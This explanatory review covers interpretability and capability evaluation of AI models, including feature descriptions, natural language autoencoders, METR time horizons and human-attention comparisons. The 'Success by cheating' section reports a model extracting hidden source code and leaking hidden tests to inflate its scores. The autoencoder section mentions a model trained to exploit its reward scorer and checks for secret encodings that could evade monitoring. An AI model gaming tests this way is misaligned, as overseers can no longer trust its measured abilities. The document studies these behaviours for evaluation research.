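In a post with the same title, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. Most descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than people's. Scores were lower for later layers and much lower for larger networks. Replacing GPT-4, now an old model, with a better one might not have helped much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

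Bills and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that were easier to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions. In one layer, these directions had an average score of 0.718 on the mixed texts, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the procedure chose directions that would score well.

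### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the features that researchers now describe come from *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths with which it uses them, it approximates an activation a as

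a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A common version of the training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be written as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, with a penalty proportional to 7, or as 5 of the third alone, with a penalty proportional to 5. Training favours the latter, so the third direction is the feature and its activation is 5.

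Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one pattern, even if many patterns share the same units. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few directions. Training would work equally well if nobody could interpret the directions, so each feature still needs a description and a test of that description.

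### Cheaper scores and weaker activations

An LLM judge can decide whether a description fits a whole text instead of predicting a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced two such tests in 2024. In *detection*, the judge reads a description and a text and answers yes or no. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are highlighted, and the judge decides whether the description fits them. Both scores are balanced accuracies, which weight active and inactive texts equally, so guessing gives 0.5.

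For the "stop" feature, suppose a researcher collects ten active texts, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten inactive ones, five of which contain "stop" in some other phrase. A judge that applied each description perfectly would produce these results:

| Description | Active texts found | Share of matches that are active | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 15 | 0.75 |
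| "stop" after "don't" | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |

If none of the inactive texts contained "stop", the first description would also score 1.00. Random texts are therefore unlikely to show that a description is too broad. A researcher who uses only the strongest activations can also miss that a description is too narrow. If the feature is most active after "don't", the top ten texts might all contain "don't stop", and the second description would look perfect.

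*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies that judge descriptions by the most activating inputs alone, because they ignore weaker activations and don't check whether every input that fits the description activates the neuron. The paper recommends correlating the neuron's activation with the presence of the described concept across all inputs. This avoids having to set a threshold for what counts as active, but people must label many more inputs.

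### Semantic regexes

Free-text descriptions can be too vague to test properly. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring ones in the 2023 study were extremely vague, and that critics suggested using a formal notation such as a programming language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one, named after the regular expressions that programmers use to search for patterns in text. They read through thousands of features and added components until they could describe every feature they examined. There are three basic components, the *primitives*, and several *modifiers* that restrict or combine them:

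| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | A pattern, but only within a topic | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies" |
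| Sequence | One pattern directly after another | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "7 p.m." |
| Alternation | Either of two patterns, separated by a vertical bar | "and" or "or" |
| Optional part | A pattern that may be absent, marked with "?" | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

One feature responded to variants of "expected to". Its semantic regex was `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`. Its free-text description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, which is true but irrelevant to the feature.

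To compare the formats, Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write and judge descriptions of 100 features per layer, in three sets of sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used two free-text methods. One lists every token with its activation, for five texts, while the other highlights the active phrases in 20 texts. The averages for GPT-2 were:

| Measure | Free text, token list | Free text, highlighted phrases | Semantic regex |
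|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

*Clarity* measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than random texts do. *Purity* measures how well the judge's matches identify texts that activate the feature. *Faithfulness* here measures whether the description fits what the model writes when the feature is amplified.

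Semantic regexes seem to lose some accuracy compared with the highlighting method, the better free-text method, although Boggust and colleagues conclude that the regexes are as accurate as free text. Across six measures and three sets of features, the regexes scored below the highlighting method in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often by little. They stayed within the statistical test's 5% margin for clarity on all three sets, but for detection and responsiveness (another matching score) on only one set each. The format may not be the only cause, because the regexes were based on ten texts instead of 20, and GPT-4o-mini had to learn the notation from a short explanation.

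Semantic regexes are shorter and more consistent. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for the highlighting method and 55 for the token list. When the researchers generated five descriptions of the same feature from different samples of its texts, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, the token-list descriptions 12.2% of the time, and the highlighting descriptions never. Consistent wording helps an analyst find duplicate features. However, requiring identical wording penalises free text, because "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" may mean the same thing.

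Researchers can also use the notation to count the parts of descriptions across a whole model. In later layers, descriptions contained more components, and a larger share of the primitives were fields. This fits earlier findings that later layers represent more complex patterns.

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understood the descriptions. They asked 24 AI experts from their own organisation to write three phrases that would activate a feature and one near miss that would not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the semantic regex as with free text.

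One person, misled by the extra detail about prediction, wrote "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the phrase strongly activated the feature. Free text sometimes worked better. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly because the feature responded more strongly to full sentences. The researchers had chosen features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study compares the formats but doesn't measure how often the descriptions are right. It also covered only 12 features, too few to show that the advantage is general.

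### What a feature does to the output

The main objection to this approach is that a description can correctly predict when a feature is active and still miss what the feature does. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The description "full stops" would get a perfect score whether the neuron makes the next word start with a capital letter or helps count sentences.

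Bills and colleagues proposed a score that does involve the output, although they mostly used correlation because it was cheaper. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the network's output probabilities changed. The score is

1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If the changes are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. The score ignores prediction errors that don't affect the output, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the simulator predicts the full-stop neuron perfectly, replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones changes nothing, so the score is 1 whatever the neuron does.

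A direct test of a description has to use it to predict an effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions this way, treating each as a claim that the neuron carries the described concept to the output. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

The faithfulness score in *Semantic Regexes* is another such test, and it was the lowest of the five scores for semantic regexes. But a low score is hard to interpret. If a feature activates on full stops and promotes capital letters, amplifying it would produce capitals, and the judge would reject a correct description of what activates it. It may be better to describe separately what activates a feature and what the feature changes.

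In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Lindsey and colleagues tested a feature's description more rigorously by changing the feature. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the description "Texas" much better than a correlation could, but the analysis takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

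### Concepts that people have no word for

OpenAI's post also warns that a neuron may represent a concept that people have no word for. Its description would then score low even if the neuron responds to one clear pattern.

In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suggest giving such concepts new words. In *neologism learning*, they add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it). For example, they added "Give me a ~concept answer" to prompts and trained "~concept" so that the model gave one-sentence answers. They then asked the model what the word meant and tested its definition with *plug-in evaluation*, in which they replace the word with the definition and check whether the model behaves the same way.

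When asked for synonyms of the learned word, Gemma-3-4B gave "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", the model replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." This was closer to the style of the learned word than the answers it gave when asked for a single sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a shorter recipe than usual, so the effect was not limited to one model.

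Plug-in evaluation avoids the full-stop problem because it tests how a definition affects the output. But "lack" passes the test without telling a person anything useful about short answers, so a definition that works on the model may not make sense to people. Longer definitions are easier to read but can describe the wrong thing. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma once described truncated sentences and random characters. The researchers also chose the concepts in these examples themselves, so the examples don't show that the method can find and explain a concept nobody had thought of. Hewitt and colleagues say that the conditions under which models can define their new words remain unknown.

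### Translating whole activations into text

Newer methods describe everything a layer represents at one token, instead of one feature at a time. *Activation oracles* answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. They train on activations for which the researchers already know the answers. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, don't need a question. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few short passages of English. Another, the reconstructor, turns the passages back into an activation ĥ. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

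FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor succeeds, and raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

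Text can get a high score without being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added other tests. They checked whether an LLM judge could use the text to recover facts that the activation should contain. Scores on these tests improved during training, though only from 83% to 86% on one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely lowered the FVE, so the two models were probably not using a secret code.

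The researchers also edited the verbalizer's text. While Claude was writing a couplet, the text suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and added the resulting difference in activations to the model. This worked about half the time. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that had been trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With an NLA, the agents could find the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

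NLA texts also contain many false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. An LLM judge that saw only the NLA text answered classification questions about the source correctly 79% to 86% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the claims in the texts had no support in the source or contradicted it. For a sentence giving a singer's real name, one NLA invented several other names. An unsupported claim may still be right about the model, since a plan to write "rabbit" would not appear in the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims.

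Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness is inherent in the score. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can do that without describing the activation correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. It tested whether a scoring model ranked the true text for an activation above eight alternatives, in 40 conversations. The model ranked the true text higher in all 320 comparisons with texts for other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of the true text that contained one to four falsified claims, where chance is 50%.

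Lek and colleagues also point out that an informative text may not improve the score. For activations scaled to length 1, the lowest expected error for a text z is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, where μ(z) is the average of the activations compatible with the text. Suppose four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A text that rules out the last two is informative, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the error remains 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the copy is about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the text helps by ruling out (0, 1). In their experiments, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

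In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used an LLM judge during training to reward true claims about the source and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate, but doing it throughout made the texts vague.

They also tested whether NLAs could show why a model gave an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model answered wrongly, they removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. An LLM judge then tried to tell from the NLA text whether the square had influenced the model. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not afterwards, and supplying activations from more layers or earlier tokens did not help much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that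 activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, even a perfect description of an activation would not reveal whether the square caused the wrong answer.

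## Rating behaviour on scales of human difficulty and human time

Someone deciding whether to give a model a task mainly wants to know whether it will succeed, and they can't tell this from a description of its activations. Developers usually offer a benchmark score. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. As Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), this average doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even when the problem is known to be very easy or very hard. It is also a poor guide to how the model will do on other mathematics benchmarks.

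A model's average score on a benchmark depends on the mix of problems. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. It will score 80% on a benchmark with four easy problems for every hard one, and 35% if the proportions are reversed. A user who knows only the score has to guess how well the model does at each level of difficulty from the few answers they have seen.

A more informative approach is to place tasks on a scale that people understand and find how far up that scale the model still succeeds. The scale can measure the abilities a task demands or the time it takes a person. The only evidence needed from the model is a record of its successes and failures, so, unlike trait readings from activations, these measures also work for closed models.

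### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level.

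In the Sally–Anne test, for example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle that asks which As must be Es might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

The two extra rubrics are *volume* and *atypicality*. Volume matters because a model that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, though ten additions need no more mathematical ability than one. Atypicality matters because a model may answer a common question from memory. Zhou and colleagues also rate how hard each question is to guess, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by chance.

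An LLM applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check that the rubrics were clear, the researchers compared the LLM's ratings with people's and report that the two sets agreed. This agreement shows that people and the LLM interpret the rubrics similarly, but testing whether questions rated 4 are harder for a model than questions rated 3 requires models' results on those questions.

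The researchers therefore tested 15 language models on the questions. For each model and rubric, they plotted how success changed as the demand rose and used the curve to estimate the model's level of ability. The 18 levels form the model's *ability profile*. Suppose there were only four abilities, and a model had levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2. If a new question demanded levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model would probably fail because it would need level 4 in the second ability and has only level 2.

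Comparing profiles is easy to follow, but Zhou and colleagues get better predictions from an *assessor*, a separate program trained to predict a model's success from a question's ratings. The assessors predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used the question's text directly. Their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks they had not seen in training, as would be the case for a user's new task. This is the best evidence that the ratings capture something that affects the performance of models as well as people.

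The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. Many had no questions at some levels of the ability they were meant to measure, or also required other abilities. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Those models are old, but developers can apply the same rubrics to new ones. *Scales++* (2025) reused 16 of the scales to choose small sets of benchmark questions for cheaper testing.

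Zhou and colleagues describe their predictions as causal explanations, for example that a model failed because its second ability was insufficient. That seems too strong. A level of 2 summarises how the model did on questions with that demand. It is a good reason to expect failure on a similar question, but it doesn't show what goes wrong inside the model.

### Human time as a unit

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a single scale with a familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes its results, describes the procedure:

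1. Collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (Times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours.)
3. Run the model on each task six times, with the tools it needs.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
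5. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h is the time horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, the log-odds must be ln 4 = 1.39, which requires a task 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes.

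The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be larger in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, a flatter curve than in the example. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It does publish 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate to the 50% ones.

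A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The model itself is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The 50% is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty about whether a model will complete a particular task is therefore about which of these groups the task belongs to.

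The human times also depend on who was timed. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had not seen the project before, so METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the sample as very small and biased towards METR's own peers.

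### How far the horizon has moved

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can put an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of about 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the long tasks have measured human times, so METR relies largely on expert estimates for these tasks.

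The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

METR added still longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the update, warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures warrant some caution because the article relies on a report by The Information.

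The update also included work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single number of hours would not show this difference, because a model that can do programming work that takes a person a week may still fail to judge an argument that a person can assess in minutes.

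### Whether longer for people means harder for models

The logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimates how difficult each task was for the AI systems and lets the relationship between difficulty and human time follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

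Longer tasks were harder overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions with the flexible curve on all 12 of their measures for tasks left out of the fitting. Predictions improved most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

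Nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. It may have another flat stretch, or a steep one, and fitting a straight line would not reveal either. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no existing measure of capability has units of equal size. Nobody has established that each doubling of the horizon is the same increase in capability, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. If the essay is right, "exponential progress" accurately describes the growth in hours but may not describe the growth in ability.

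Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured human time, so METR used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian did not examine how errors in the human times affect the results, and they assumed for their analysis that the tasks were representative of real ones.

Human time can also fail altogether as a measure of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people and hard for models, while other tasks would take people extremely long and models very little time. Sorting a million names by hand is an example of the second kind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields and found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. For questions about videos,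 human time was only weakly related to models' success, so a horizon had little meaning.

Timing people is also expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts human times from models' results, which could make new benchmarks cheaper to build. These predictions are less useful for finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. If a model fails a task that takes a person one minute, a method that treats failure as a sign that the task takes people a long time will tend to overestimate the human time.

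### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than typical real-world work. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

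OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A person could not have predicted these differences from a time horizon. An ability profile might predict them better if the tasks demand different abilities, though nobody seems to have tried this on OpenAI's data.

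In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as the Google estimate and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

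Some of that gap comes from whose time is measured. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the relevant area may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If the company figures are based on experts' times and the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is about three- or fourfold, which is still large. The messiness of real work could account for it. The comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons, so some of the error may be in the extrapolation and not in METR's measurements. Either way, a 16-hour horizon does not guarantee that the model can take over two days of an experienced employee's work.

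METR has also tried a scale in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people become cheaper than the AI system. METR applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

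This avoids classifying each attempt as a success or a failure, and it includes the cost of computing. But the human reference is weaker than for most of the time-horizon tasks, because it comes from interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. METR calls the $2,500 figure very uncertain.

### Success by cheating

Demand scales and time horizons both depend on whether a model succeeded and don't record how it did so. This became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information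 about the hidden tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with solving tasks it may be unable to solve, while counting them as failures assumes that it could not have solved them without cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

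The automatic scorer alone cannot show how a model got its answers, just as accuracy alone could not show whether a melanoma classifier relied on ink. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A time horizon in hours therefore depends partly on human judgements about those runs.

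## What counts as human reasoning, and why it is hard to define

A model can pass a METR task by extracting hidden source code, and its score won't show that a skilled person would have solved the task differently. People who ask whether a model "reasons like a human" care about such differences, but the phrase can mean at least four things. A model might:

- use the same evidence as people;
- make the same errors;
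- group things in the same way;
- give the same justification for its answers.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses melanoma whenever a lesion has an irregular border, while a classifier does so whenever the lesion is dark:

| Lesion | Border | Colour | Correct answer | Dermatologist | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Irregular | Dark | Melanoma | Melanoma | Melanoma |
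| B | Irregular | Pale | Melanoma | Melanoma | Benign |
| C | Smooth | Dark | Melanoma | Benign | Melanoma |
| D | Smooth | Pale | Benign | Benign | Benign |

The dermatologist and the classifier each get three of the four lesions right, and both use only the lesion, so a heatmap for the classifier could match the dermatologist's outline perfectly. But they make different errors, and they group the lesions differently: the dermatologist treats A like B, while the classifier treats A like C.

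If a language model trained on dermatologists' reports wrote the classifier's explanations, it might cite the irregular border to justify the verdict on A, as the dermatologist would. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, so researchers could learn little from a matching justification about whether the classifier meets the other three standards. Evidence and errors are easier to compare directly, but only if researchers know what evidence people use.

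### What people need to see

Boggust and colleagues describe their overlap scores as a comparison with human reasoning, but they acknowledge that annotations usually mark the labelled object rather than what a person needs to recognise it. A person may need only a dog's face to recognise the dog, but may need to see a player or the ice to know that a round black object is a hockey puck.

Suppose the box around a dog contains 10,000 pixels, of which the face takes up 1,500. A model that uses the whole face and nothing else has a ground truth coverage of 0.15. If a puck covers 100 pixels and a model uses it together with 900 pixels of ice, the model's saliency coverage is 0.1. Both models score badly even though they may be using the same evidence as a person.

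Researchers can get closer to the evidence people use by asking them to show it. In two online games, players picked out the parts of a photograph that would help a partner recognise the object, and the partner saw only those parts. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared these choices with the saliency maps of 84 image classifiers. Players concentrated on animals' faces and on the parts of objects that people use, such as the spade of a shovel, which supports the point about the dog.

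The human reference was how often players clicked each pixel, the model evidence was plain gradients, and the comparison rule was a rank correlation. To find the human ceiling, Fel and colleagues repeatedly split the players into two random halves and correlated the halves' average maps. This gave a ceiling of 0.66, and they expressed each model's score as a percentage of it. The best match, the network DenseNet121, reached 38%, or a correlation of about 0.25.

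More accurate networks did not match people better. The most accurate one classified 85.8% of images correctly and reached 22% of the ceiling, the same share as a network that classified 63% correctly. These networks are now old, and the study used only one saliency method, so some of the decline may have come from the gradients. In the larger game, the partner was also a neural network, so players may have learned to click what helped the network. But the trend was similar in the smaller game, where both players were human.

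Clicks also cluster near the centre of photographs. Fel and colleagues found that only half of the 84 networks did better than the average click map, which contains no information about any particular image.

They also distinguished the location of the important evidence from how an observer uses it. They showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each photograph contained an animal. Networks did the same task. Two observers can rely on the same region but need different amounts of it, so this test can detect differences that a map of the region would miss. Again, more accurate networks tended to be less like people.

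Training on the players' maps raised one network from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling. Dembinsky and colleagues found that such an increase may come mostly from changing the map. But this network also became about 4% more accurate and used partially visible objects in a more human-like way, although the training did not target that. This suggests that the training changed more than the map.

### Where people look

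Clicks record what people believe is important, while eye-tracking records where they look, and the two may differ. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthrige and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 49 undergraduates on 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. Twenty-two students described the scene, and the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

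The researchers compared the students' gaze with the attention weights of models writing captions. They trained four small models, one for each combination of two ways of processing the image and two ways of generating words, and tested two larger ones, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. For models with many attention maps, they used the map that best matched people's gaze on a separate set of images.

The comparison rule was the rank correlation between a model's map and each student's gaze. The human ceiling was the average correlation between two students doing the same task, 0.272 for judging attention and 0.248 for describing. The table shows percentages of this ceiling, before and after removing the general tendency to look at the centre:

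| Map | Judging attention | Centre removed | Describing | Centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM, the best small model | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Average gaze on the other 199 photographs | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

In the description task, the average gaze on other photographs reached 94% of the ceiling, although it contained no information about the photograph being tested. It scored higher than all four small models and as well as Molmo. An unadjusted score of 89% is therefore weak evidence that a model picks out the same things as people in a particular photograph.

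The task also affects where people look. Outlines of people predicted students' gaze better when the students were judging attention than when they were describing the scene. A photograph therefore has no single human reference until the researcher specifies the viewers' task.

The ceiling of 0.272 is not comparable to the 0.66 that Fel and colleagues reported, because it is based on comparing individuals, while theirs is based on comparing averages, in which individual differences partly cancel out. A model can exceed a ceiling based on individuals, as in the odd-one-out study. Under simple assumptions, one person's correlation with the average of many people is about the square root of the correlation between two people, or √0.272 = 0.52. A map of average gaze would then score about 190% of the ceiling, so a model at 89% may still have a lot of room to improve. Christian and colleagues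 also compared average maps using five other measures and split-half ceilings, and found that the way a model generated words still made the same difference to its match with people.

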